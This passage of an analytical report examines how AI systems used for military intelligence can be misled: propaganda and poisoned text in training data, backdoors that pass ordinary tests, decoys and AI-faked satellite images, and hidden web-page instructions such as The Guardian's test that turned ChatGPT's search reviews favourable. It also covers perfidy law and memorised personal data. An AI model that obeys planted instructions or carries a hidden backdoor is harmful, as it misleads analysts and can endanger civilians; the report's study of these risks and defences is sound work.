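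DFRLab couldn't test whether models had absorbed the articles, because most of them are newer than the training data of the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, which ends in December 2023. It tested for memorised older propaganda instead, giving the model only the opening of each article:

- An article from 2023 by the Russian state broadcaster RT, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, came out almost verbatim. Common Crawl had saved it at least 17 times.
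- Nothing came out from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- Articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, had never reached the archive, because the sites load their text in a way that the crawler can't read. Some press releases on the same sites had, and the model reproduced one about a Chinese state television documentary almost verbatim.

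This is good evidence that some state propaganda gets into the weights of a major open model, and that the number of pages is a poor guide to which propaganda does. But a model that has memorised a false article won't necessarily repeat its claims as fact. It may also have been trained on rebuttals, and the test doesn't show how it would answer a question about the laboratories.

Propaganda can also reach training data through more respectable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found links to the network among the sources of Wikipedia, which developers tend to trust. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, studied search, measuring how often chatbots cite state-aligned media. FDD (2026) counted citations because there is no agreed way to measure bias.

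### State media and the slant of finished models

The strongest evidence that governments already affect models through training concerns ordinary state media rather than a hidden network. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a large public training set for text that matched Chinese state-coordinated news. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the set's Chinese-language portion. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

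To test whether such articles change a model's answers, the researchers gave Llama 2 13B extra training on them. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. This extra training came after the main training and used only these articles, which probably gave them more influence than if they had been scattered among billions of other documents.

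Commercial models show the same pattern. Nine people compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. This difference could partly reflect how people write in Chinese, whether or not the text is censored. But across 37 countries, models also favoured governments more in the languages of places with less press freedom. Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the main tests on newer models and found the results held.

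This seems to conflict with the finding that fine-tuning wipes out planted preferences. But state media has published many more documents over many years, and fine-tuning may correct opinions less in Chinese than in English. The practical risk for an intelligence analyst is that a model may describe a Chinese official more favorably when asked in Chinese than when asked in English. That could distort a political assessment, but it is unlikely to change the recorded location of a target.

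### Defences at the training stage

Developers can try to keep planted text out of training data. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and comparing saved copies of a page to spot text that appeared suddenly. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a claim only if it appears on many separate sites, though an attacker with 150 sites could fake that agreement.

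Because the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, a filter has to catch almost all of them. If it catches 99%, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to get 25,000 into the data being filtered. That is harder, but a government that already publishes millions of articles could feasibly do it. Removing clean documents by mistake does little harm. A filter that wrongly dropped 0.01% of the 9.7 billion documents left in Olmo 3's collection would remove about a million pages, and the model would hardly change.

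The owners of those pages might mind more, because a filter that prefers established sources would protect a model from a false claim that a village clinic is a barracks but might also remove the clinic's own page.

Filters are also weakest for languages in which little text exists, where an army may need them most. Graf and colleagues warn that attackers can flood such languages more easily. Some attacks may get past any inspection of the data, according to the full title of *Phantom Transfer* (2026). Hu and colleagues therefore recommend also controlling what an agent may do, for example by requiring a person to confirm risky commands. Confirmation would have stopped their own attack if the person had read the command, but it wouldn't stop a model from giving a wrong answer about a building.

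### Poisoning and military models

None of these studies and audits reports a military model poisoned through public text. The experiments used models the researchers had trained or altered themselves, and the propaganda audits tested civilian products.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that poisoning hasn't happened. A model with a good backdoor passes ordinary tests, so an army could use one for years without noticing. An army that did notice would have little reason to say so, especially if it had already used the model to choose targets.

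Poisoning a military model this way may not be easy, though. The attacker has to post the text long before an army adopts the model, get it past filters whose details are mostly secret, and guess what military users will type. A classified network with no internet connection also blocks some attacks, such as the one in the October 2026 experiment, where the agents had to fetch a program from the internet. A backdoor that only changes an answer would still work there. For most attackers, planting false pages for analysts and their software to find is probably simpler than trying to change the model's weights.

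Armies could reduce the risk by training separate models on text they have chosen, as some researchers propose for other reasons, but a useful model still needs a great deal of text, and most of it comes from the web. To prove that a model had been poisoned, an investigator would need both the developer's training data, where the planted documents would be, and the army's record of the model's answers.

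## False content aimed at intelligence analysts and their software

An army can mislead enemy intelligence without corrupting training data by putting false material where analysts and their software will read it the same day. It may learn within hours whether the enemy has reacted. In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that the rise of AI analysis based on large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a military strategy, which could profoundly affect civilian uses of data. Their examples are the American use of Maven in Iran and similar decision support systems in Russia, China and Israel.

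Armies have always tried to deceive enemy commanders. Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, expect them to try to deceive the algorithms that advise those commanders as well. Software processes far more material than a human staff can read, which gives a deceiver more places to plant false content, and a trick that fools one copy of a program will probably fool the others. A commander who sees only a label on a map also misses odd details in the source material that might have made a human reader suspicious.

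*Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, by Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, noted that AI developers had begun advertising systems that act on battlefield data as well as analyse it. With such a system, fewer people have a chance to notice a false item before it does harm.

China's People's Liberation Army already trains for "counter-AI warfare". As Singer and Graham (2025) describe it in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, this includes changing how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and feeding junk data to an opponent. Chinese teams also practise spotting when their own machines are wrong.

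Deception can leave an enemy unsure what to believe, as a flood of junk posts does, or make the enemy confident of something false. A 1981 CIA research project, which Ryan and Singer summarise, recommended aiming for false confidence where possible. A confident commander acts on the false belief instead of waiting and looking for more information, as a confused one may.

### Decoys on the ground and in flight data

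In June 2025 the United States misled people who track aircraft online, apparently without publishing anything false. One group of B-2 stealth bombers flew east from Missouri to attack three Iranian nuclear sites while others flew west over the Pacific as a decoy. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said only "an extremely small number of planners" and senior leaders knew about the deception (Olay, *Hegseth, Caine Laud Success of U.S. Strike on Iran Nuke Sites*).

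The War Zone's *B-2 Used As Decoy For Iran Strike Mission Is Stuck In Hawaii* describes the westward flight as a ruse designed to exploit the open-source community. That is the outlet's interpretation, but Hunterbrook, a news company that followed the flights that night, reports that the Pentagon told The Wall Street Journal the westbound bombers were intentionally noisy. The War Zone thinks perhaps only two B-2s went west, with enough tankers to suggest a larger force.

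Hunterbrook's reporter tracked eight tankers leaving Oklahoma and found air traffic control audio about a westbound refuelling, with a callsign that B-2s were known to use. Then a resident of Warsaw, Missouri, posted that nine B-2s had just flown over "headed due east". Hunterbrook correctly reported that some B-2s were flying west and others east. Other outlets, citing anonymous officials, reported that the bombers were going to Guam.

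A program that looks for fake pictures would have flagged nothing, because the tankers, the audio and the westbound bombers were all real. Software that judged the direction by the amount of evidence alone would probably have picked west, and might have discarded one person's Facebook post as an error.

It is unclear whether the decoy fooled Iran. Caine said that Iranian fighters did not fly and that air defences apparently did not see the bombers, but stealth aircraft with fighters sweeping ahead of them might have got through without the decoy.

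Ukraine's wooden copies of HIMARS rocket launchers had a more measurable effect. Russian drones spotted them and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired cruise missiles. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles* traces the usual figure of at least ten missiles within a few weeks to a senior Ukrainian official who spoke anonymously to The Washington Post. Ukraine had only 16 real launchers at the front at the time, according to The War Zone's *Ukraine Situation Report*. The official had a reason to exaggerate, though ten missiles is not implausible.

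Decoys can also corrupt the public record of a war. Kyiv Post describes a video published by LostArmour, a Russian website that catalogues Ukrainian losses, supposedly showing a missile destroying an IRIS-T air defence system. Several Russian bloggers celebrated the strike, but Ukrainian commentators replied that the missile had hit a decoy, which stood where Russia had already destroyed an older system. Each side had an interest in its version, and the video could be genuine whether the target was real or a decoy. If the Ukrainians were right, an analyst relying on LostArmour's list would undercount Ukraine's launchers by one.

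Posts staged to draw fire are harder to document. Leviev suspected one at Popasna but offered no proof. The hobbyist who posted coordinates in Yemen seems to have made an honest mistake, though an analyst could not have known whether the error was deliberate.

### Fake satellite images

During the 2026 war the Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted before-and-after satellite images of an American radar in Qatar that an Iranian drone had supposedly destroyed. The post had more than 950,000 views. DW's *Fact check* (2026) found that the pictures showed a US naval base in Bahrain. The "before" image matched a Google Earth capture from February 2025, including the positions of the vehicles, and the "after" image was an AI-altered version in which buildings had changed shape.

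Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite images showed damage there. The fake showed the wrong place and got the details of the damage wrong, but it was close to a real event. Such pictures are harder to dismiss and could mislead someone trying to judge what a strike achieved. They may also lead people to doubt the genuine images.

Another fake showed smoke rising from the Ras Laffan refinery in Qatar. It came from an account on X posing as MizarVision, a Chinese satellite intelligence company that publishes only on Weibo and WeChat. Someone had added near-identical plumes of smoke to a real layout of oil tanks. Dawn's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, a story from the news agency AFP, describes other accounts that pose as open-source investigators. DW notes that similar fakes circulated during the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025,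 and that Russia faked satellite images after a Malaysian airliner was shot down in 2014.

One of these fakes carried a visible watermark from Google's Gemini, and AFP found gibberish coordinates and an invisible Google watermark in another. A careful forger would leave fewer traces, so the fakes that journalists catch are probably cruder than average.

The United States has its own satellites and would be hard to fool this way about a large base. Militias and small armies that rely on commercial images are more vulnerable, as are journalists and aid workers. In 2026 they also had fewer recent images to check fakes against. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that Planet Labs, a large commercial satellite operator, extended its delay on high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks. Satellite companies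 restricted images during the war to prevent their use in targeting, but the delay also meant that a fake could spread for two weeks before anyone could check it against a real image from Planet Labs.

### Hidden instructions in web pages

A false picture can mislead a person or a program, but hidden instructions affect only the program. A model that fetches a web page cannot reliably distinguish text it should analyse from instructions it should follow. Someone can therefore hide instructions in a page, for instance as white text on a white background, and the model may follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

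In December 2024 The Guardian tested ChatGPT's search tool on a made-up product page for a camera. The tool's assessment of the original page was positive but balanced. After the newspaper added hidden instructions to review the camera favourably, the assessment was entirely positive, even when the page contained negative reviews. Developers now train models to resist such instructions, but the training does not always work.

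There appears to be no public report of anyone using the technique against an intelligence service. In principle, hidden text could lead a model to leave a document out of a summary or to describe a site as unimportant. An analyst who checked the page in a browser would see nothing unusual. To find the hidden text, she would have to look at the exact text the model received, which software could show her.

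The possible damage also depends on what the model is allowed to do. A model that can only write summaries can at worst produce a misleading one, but a model that can edit target records could introduce an error that remains after the conversation ends. Keeping the model on a classified network would not help if someone had copied the page onto that network.

### Copies that look like agreement

Analysts usually trust a report more when several sources agree. Ryan and Singer's maxims include a rule about this named after R.V. Jones, a British scientific intelligence adviser in the Second World War: deception becomes harder as the victim gets more channels of information, but the victim is more likely to believe it when the deceiver controls more of those channels.

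As an invented example, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a building is a headquarters, and that a post calling it one is four times as likely to appear if it is a headquarters than if it is not. Five independent posts would raise the probability to about 99%. If all five copy a single post, they count as one, and the probability should rise only to about 31%. An analyst or program that mistakes the copies for independent reports will be almost certain that the building is a headquarters when it probably is not.

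Respected sources can also repeat one another's mistakes. *Fact check* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026) reports that AI-generated pictures of Iran from the news agency SalamPix misled several newsrooms in 2026, including DW's own. The Decoder lists Der Spiegel, Die Zeit and Stern among the German outlets affected by images from the same supply chain. An Iranian photographer admitted passing on material from a Revolutionary Guards platform without labelling it. A reader who saw such pictures in three outlets might reasonably have thought that three sets of editors had checked them.

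Reports that differ in their details aren't necessarily independent. In March 2023, pro-Russian accounts and Russian state television claimed that a missile had destroyed a secret NATO command post under the Ukrainian city of Lviv. Snopes found that the reports gave widely different depths for the bunker but made the same central claim. People who embellish a rumour can produce the same kind of variation as witnesses who remember an event differently.

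Agreement between sources is much stronger evidence when they could not easily have copied each other. After the 2020 Beirut port explosion, people posted thousands of pictures from balconies, cars and streets across the city. A forger would have had to produce thousands of pictures that were consistent with each other. Cody Buntain, who builds AI tools for analysing social media in wars and disasters, says in the University of Maryland College of Information's *When the Feed Becomes the Front Line* that so many perspectives made it possible to be very certain about the damage.

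Software can help tell the two situations apart by comparing posts for shared wording or pictures. Among 10,000 posts there are about 50 million pairs, which would take a person about seven working years to compare at one second per pair. A program can finish quickly and trace many of the posts to one origin. However, a language model can reword each copy and an image model can alter each picture, so the matches may disappear. Buntain therefore also looks at who posted something, how old the account is, what it shared before and how the material spread.

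Companies sell tools for comparing sources. In 2023 the American firm Primer demonstrated its Command software on posts and news from the first days of the Israel-Hamas war. *How an AI company parsed misinformation early in Israel-Hamas war* (Demarest, 2023) reports the chief executive's statement that the software finds points on which sources conflict and scores them. This is a seller's description, without error rates. A tool that works as described should have flagged the disagreement over which way the B-2s were flying, but it would not have flagged the SalamPix pictures if every outlet carried them without objection.

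Public refutations are a weaker safeguard against false claims than they used to be. Buntain says that false claims on early social media attracted visible corrections, which researchers could use as data, but now people anywhere may deny a true event for money or ideology. In poorer or more tightly controlled places, most of the available posts may come from whoever is powerful enough to publish, so an analyst who compared more of them would mostly learn more about that group's version of events.

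It is therefore hard to say whether automation improves verification overall. Buntain argues that researchers should test whether a person makes better decisions with a model than without one, and measure how people come to trust it. There seem to be no published figures of that kind for false open-source intelligence. A detection tool gave DW's picture of burning Qatari oil fields a 73% chance of being AI-made, but a single score doesn't show how often the tool is right, and the picture already had a visible watermark.

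Commentators therefore make stronger claims than the evidence supports. An article in War on the Rocks contends that technologies of misdirection are winning. *Anchoring Intelligence* (Krohley, 2025) warns that the US military's AI platforms are only as good as their inputs. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) objects that the Pentagon funds tools to detect fake images, video and audio, while adversaries are poisoning the models themselves. Those tools would also have missed the flight over the Pacific.

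Automation probably helps analysts when there are many independent records, as in Beirut, and the software shows how many separate origins a claim has. It is likely to do harm when there are few records and the software reports only how many posts agree.

### Lawful ruses and perfidy

International law allows armies to deceive each other with ruses of war, as long as the ruses break no other rule of the law of armed conflict (Rule 57 of the ICRC's study of customary law, in the chapter *Deception*, 2012). CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a legal guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. The B-2 flight and the wooden launchers were ruses of this kind. Hidden text that leads an enemy's model to overlook a tank column is probably lawful too, just as camouflage is.

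Perfidy is deception that exploits the law's own protections, for example by pretending to surrender and then opening fire. CCDCOE sets out four conditions for it under customary law:

1. The deception concerns a protection that the law of armed conflict specifically gives to a person, object or activity.
2. It invites the enemy to believe that this protection applies.
3. The deceiver intends to betray that belief.
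4. The enemy suffers death or injury as a result.

The ICRC would add capture to the fourth condition, and the United States would not. Damage to property alone is not enough for either.

An army that lists a missile store online as a school is claiming a protection the building does not have. If the only result is that the enemy leaves the missiles alone, the listing is probably not perfidy, because it has killed or injured nobody. It probably would be perfidy if soldiers hid in the building and shot at a patrol that had held its fire because of the listing. Some false claims of protection are unlawful even when nobody is hurt, such as painting a red cross on an ammunition truck.

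The ban on perfidy is difficult to apply when only software reads the false signal. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) describes a hypothetical convoy that broadcasts humanitarian codes, so the enemy's system classifies it as medical and recommends holding fire. The convoy then releases armed drones that kill soldiers. On a strict reading, this may not be perfidy, because a program has no beliefs and no human was deceived.

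The article's three legal scholars prefer to ask whether the signal made the system act as the law requires towards something protected. If it did, and the attacker exploited that restraint to kill, they would call it perfidy. Otherwise, they point out, the army whose software most reliably spares medical convoys would be the easiest to ambush, and would have a reason to make it less careful. This is a good argument for their reading, but it is not settled law.

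### False data that leads to a strike on civilians

Suppose an army plants photographs suggesting that a block of flats is its headquarters, and the enemy bombs the flats. The deceiving army has in effect chosen the victims, even though the enemy fired the missile. Corn (2026), in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, asks when the deceiver is responsible in such cases.

One test of responsibility is who controlled the weapon. Under the *Oslo Manual*, a set of rules written by legal experts, a person who takes control of a weapon system becomes responsible for its use, to a degree that depends on how much control they had and for how long. An army that hacked an enemy missile and steered it into the flats would clearly be responsible. Corn, a former legal adviser to US Cyber Command, thinks it is much harder to argue that corrupting an enemy's decision amounts to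 control. The enemy still had to choose the target, and treating the deceiver as in control might excuse the enemy from its duty to check the target.

Another test is whether the deceiver could have foreseen the deaths. The manual suggests that foreseeable civilian harm may make the deceiver responsible under the general duty to take precautions. If applied strictly, this test could forbid deceptions that most people accept. On D-Day the Allies dropped dummy parachutists across inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German forces away from the beaches, and they could have foreseen that German troops would fire there.

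Intent separates these cases better than foreseeability does. The planners meant the dummies to move German soldiers and accepted harm to residents as a risk. Someone who labels the flats a headquarters, knowing that families live there and hoping for a missile, needs the strike on civilians for the plan to work, so it is hard to see why that should count as an ordinary ruse.

The law can hold both sides responsible, which also answers Corn's worry about excusing the attacker. The attacker must still verify a target, and a deceiver must take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from attack. If the flats had a public listing with residents' names, the false photographs would not excuse an attacker who never looked for it. Corn leaves open how far armies must check the origin and reliability of the data their AI systems use. That question may matter more in practice than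 the deceiver's liability, because an attacker can refuse to fire without knowing who planted the data.

### Harm to information that civilians use

False data meant for an enemy can also reach civilians. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* points out that civilian and military users share and reuse many of the same datasets, so corruption can spread to civilian infrastructure and humanitarian work. For example, an army that moves a bridge on a public map to confuse enemy planners may also mislead ambulance drivers, who are less likely than the planners to have a satellite image to check the map against.

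False information about where aid is available can keep people from reaching it and make relief work slower and more expensive, according to Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Disinformation and Civilian Protection*. The organisation cautions that it is often hard to trace a particular injury to a false claim. A family that drove to the wrong crossing, for example, may never learn why.

The law deals with this poorly. *Liar's war* (2021) argues that the traditional treatment of disinformation as a permissible ruse no longer fits the harm it can do to civilians, such as provoking violence against them or distorting information they need to survive. *Addressing the Gray Zone Between the Law of War and Information Operations* finds that the law of war barely addresses the subject, but would accept information operations while reducing the harm they cause. *Foghorns of war* (2023), by ICRC legal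 advisers Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha, stresses that existing law already sets limits. An army that posted a false evacuation route to send families into a minefield would be directing harm at civilians, whatever it called the operation.

Deception can also make true pages less useful. If armies list enough barracks as clinics, analysts will sensibly give less weight to any page that describes a building as a clinic. A real village clinic's page would then offer it less protection, even though nobody had altered the page.

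## The proposal to keep personal data out of training

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed keeping personal data out of commercial models so that armies cannot use those models to find people. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, the research group that helped make the Airwars story, and Whittaker is president of the Signal Foundation, which runs an encrypted messaging service. Their argument concerns what armies call ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance), and it has four steps:

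1. Developers train commercial foundation models on personal data, which they scrape from the web or buy from brokers.
2. This data has intelligence value. Records that help a company sell advertisements can also help an army find someone.
3. Nobody can reliably remove the data from a trained model or stop outsiders from extracting it.
4. Anyone with access to a commercial model, including an enemy, therefore gains some ability to watch and target the people in its training data.

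The paper proposes that developers remove personal data from training sets and that armed forces keep their systems separate from commercial models. AI Now Institute's *Mind the Gap*, a short summary of the paper, says that separate systems and action on personal data "will be necessary", whereas the paper says only that they "may be". The paper also suggests that limits on selling personal data should cover models trained on it. A US order of February 2024 restricts bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to countries such as China, but a foreign army could still download a model trained on the same data.

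The paper's main precedent is Lavender, the Israeli program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The paper acknowledges that Lavender is not a foundation model, although Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* describes it as one. Whittaker told Defense One that Ukraine couldn't build such a system because it lacked fine-grained surveillance data on Russia's population. Ukraine could use commercial models trained on a great deal of Russian web text, so her remark suggests that the information these models retain is a poor substitute for an intelligence service's own files.

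### Computing power and weapons of mass destruction

Khlaaf and colleagues think governments have regulated the wrong things. Fear that AI would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons led to reporting rules for models trained with a lot of computing power and proposals to limit the release of model weights. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Almost no model exceeded the main threshold in 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

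ChatBIT supports their criticism. Its base model had 13 billion weights and was trained on about a trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the total was about 8 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. But the threshold was meant to alert the government to the most capable models, so the fact that it misses a small military chatbot is a weak reason to drop the rules about computing power, though it is a good reason to add rules about data.

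Their case against restricting weights is less convincing. They call restriction futile because outsiders can extract training data and copy a model's behaviour by querying it. But in one study they cite, researchers stole only "part of a production language model", according to the title. A company that hosts a model can also ban users, which nobody can do once the weights are public.

### What models remember about people

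Developers almost certainly train on personal data. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) collected 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers from a single training set derived from Common Crawl.

Some developers remove such details. Before training on *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, its developers replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders. On the village clinic's page, this would hide the telephone number but leave the doctor's name and the location. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues went further and dropped PDFs that linked a particular person to medical, employment or location details, unless the PDFs were of a type meant for the public.

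Whether personal data can be extracted from a model depends heavily on how often it appeared in training. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) planted made-up biographies in the training text of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, repeating some of them as many as 256 times. When the larger model had seen a biography 16 times among 100 billion tokens, it could almost always supply a missing detail if given most of the text. It did much worse if given only the name. It also recalled biographies less well when the 16 copies were among 500 billion tokens. In the poisoning experiments, by contrast, the size of the training set made little difference, perhaps because all the poisoned documents taught one simple response.

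Models reproduce even less of the personal data that occurs naturally on the web. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested models of up to 13 billion weights on contact details from their own training data, in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens preceding each one, the largest model reproduced about 1.1% of email addresses and 0.2% of phone numbers. Most of these successes relied on clues in the prompt, such as a name that made the address easy to guess, or a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. Excluding prompts with strong clues reduced the success rate to almost zero.

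Nazare and colleagues are more worried, because models also reproduced contact details from English pages when prompted in Italian, Spanish, French or German. But the prompts worked much less often when their wording changed, even within English. The prompts also contained 200 tokens of the original page, and an intelligence officer who has that much of the page will usually have the phone number too.

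These models are small by current standards, and larger ones memorise more. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this for email addresses and phone numbers. Hosting a model does not prevent it from reproducing memorised text either. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce the whole of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word. They tried only fourteen books, and websites quote these two very often.

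The identification tests are better evidence for the argument than these attempts to extract contact details. The open-weight model Kimi K3 often named an interviewee before any search result mentioned them, but those interviewees had publicised themselves. Models probably hold usable information about people who are written about on many pages, and very little about most others. That is somewhat reassuring for the clinic's doctor, but not for senior officers, officials or well-known activists, whom intelligence services are more likely to look for.

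### Removing data from a finished model

If developers could make a finished model forget a person, they wouldn't need to clean the training data first. Researchers call this unlearning, and it usually means further training that makes the model less likely to produce the unwanted text. Wei and colleagues tried three methods on half of the biographies that their largest model had seen 256 times. Every method also damaged the model's memory of the other half, which it was supposed to keep. Nazare and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fact deleted in English typically survived in Spanish or Chinese.

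Unlearning is also easy to reverse. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu et al., 2026) reports that models quickly recover "forgotten" knowledge when someone trains them again. The method it proposes resists this better, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep trying to recover the knowledge.

Khlaaf and colleagues are largely right that nobody can reliably remove personal data from a trained model. They also claim that unlearning can let someone reconstruct the deleted records, but the study they cite examined simple models, not large language models.

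### Filtering in "Deep Ignorance"

Filtering the data before training works much better, at least for some subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without text related to biological threats. Their software flagged every document that contained at least two technical terms from a list. The strict filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining collection. In a milder version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens and put the harmless ones back. The two-stage filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

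The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the harder of two tests of the filtered subject, they did no better than chance. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted this throughout, whereas people can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps.

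The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not very many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They expect collecting good text to be harder for an attacker than running the training. Their biology text was part of a larger group of research datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 in total to make, and they suggest that collecting such text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars.

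Two later studies used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to match their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion weights, on medical text. When they filtered whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with training against the unwanted subject during pretraining. A model with a billion weights then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone.

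Personal data is probably harder to filter than hazardous biology. Hazardous biology has its own vocabulary and appears in relatively few documents, while names, employers and home towns appear in news reports, court records, obituaries and encyclopaedias. A filter based on a list of terms would flag much of the web. Removing only the names would discard less text, but the software would have to distinguish a historical figure's name from a village doctor's.

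Resistance to retraining would also protect people less. O'Brien and colleagues measured how hard it was to restore a model's information about a whole field, but an army that wants to add information about 5,000 enemy officers to a model needs only the files it already has on them. It can also put a file into the model's input without retraining the model.

### Posts that a filtered model can look up

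A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 biology questions that a non-expert could easily answer if given the summary of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when they were given the summary. A different safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes text on the subject, prevented this. But none of the defences, alone or in combination, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends combining filtering with other defences, though it describes filtering as one of the most durable for open-weight models.

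This is a serious problem for the proposal, because a user can supply a public post just as easily. In the experiment with Reddit-based interviews, Kimi K3 with web search named the right person about 47% of the time, and in about half of those cases the name first came from a search result. A version of Kimi K3 with no names in its weights would still have identified about 24% of the people, if it searched equally well. The true figure would probably be higher, because search might also have found some of the names the model already knew.

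O'Brien and colleagues point out that when dangerous information is easy to find, a model adds little, because people can search for it themselves. That is less reassuring for targeting, where the model mainly saves labour. An army may not have the staff to read a million accounts, even though a person could read any one of them.

Much of the ability to find people also comes from text that is not personal. A model that places a commuter in Melbourne because of a "hook turn" is using knowledge of traffic rules, not personal data about the commuter. Removing all such knowledge would leave a model with almost no knowledge of geography. So Khlaaf and colleagues are probably right that commercial models spread the ability to surveil and target people, but wrong about the main reason. The models' general knowledge and speed matter more than the personal data in their weights, so removing that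 data would leave most of the ability in place.

Filtering would help more where looking up personal data is difficult or leaves a trace. On an isolated network, a model can search only what someone has copied there. On a hosted service, the developer could keep personal data in a separate database, open it only to trusted users and log their queries. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for biology, but note that it would not work for open-weight models.

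### What filtering would cost, and rivals that do not filter

A model loses little general knowledge when some of the web is left out of its training data. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, with and without pages from sites whose robots.txt file blocked AI crawlers in January 2025. Leaving those sites out made the collection 8% smaller. The average score on ten general tests was 42.5% with them and 42.8% without, which is effectively no difference. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well gave an average of 42.6%.

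However, the models became worse at handling facts from tables and lists and at resisting claims written to deceive them, and leaving out medical publishers reduced their biomedical knowledge. The experiment is only a rough guide to the effect of removing personal data, because it removed whole sites for other reasons and used small models. A filter that dropped every page naming a living person would remove far more than 8%.

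An army might lose little if its model retained information about fewer people, because the army has its own files, which are easier to check than what a model has learned. It would lose more if the filter deleted whole documents, since pages that name people also describe places. For example, deleting a clinic's web page because it names a doctor would remove some evidence that the building is a clinic. Masking the doctor's name would keep that evidence.

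Developers who don't filter are a bigger obstacle. If every American company removed personal data and Moonshot did not, any army could run Kimi K3 instead. Companies would still have reason to filter, because doing so gives rivals little advantage and stops their own models from revealing people's details. But unfiltered models, including older ones, would still expose those people.

### Separate military models

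The proposal to separate military systems from commercial models would protect armies more directly than it would protect the public. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that an army cannot trace the web text and human labour that went into a commercial model, so it cannot rule out poisoning. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases", but the Pentagon has since made deals to run commercial models on classified networks.

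The paper warns that separate models would still make mistakes and that attackers could still extract their training data. It also recommends that governments assess whether anyone can build such models without commercial sources. That may be difficult, because armies don't have enough text of their own. Unit 8200 reportedly gathered 100 billion words of Arabic, one of the largest military collections known, but that is only about 2% of the amount of text used to train the larger Olmo 3 model.

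Separation could also make privacy worse. Unit 8200 trained on intercepted calls because the web lacked the dialects the unit needed. An army that gave up web text would have even more reason to collect private conversations. Khlaaf and colleagues recommend limiting the collection and transfer of personal data for intelligence purposes. Those limits would address this problem, but an army would have to accept them as well as the separation.

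### Opting out of crawling

Site owners can already ask AI companies not to train on their pages, but few do. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million websites in five European countries in October 2026. The share that had opted out ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl, which leaves out sites that block its crawler.

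Website platforms and hosting companies, rather than site owners, had set between 15% and 78% of these opt-outs by default, depending on the country. When a company turned the opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of its sites had it, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on. A campaign to protect people's text would therefore achieve more by persuading a few platforms than by persuading thousands of site owners.

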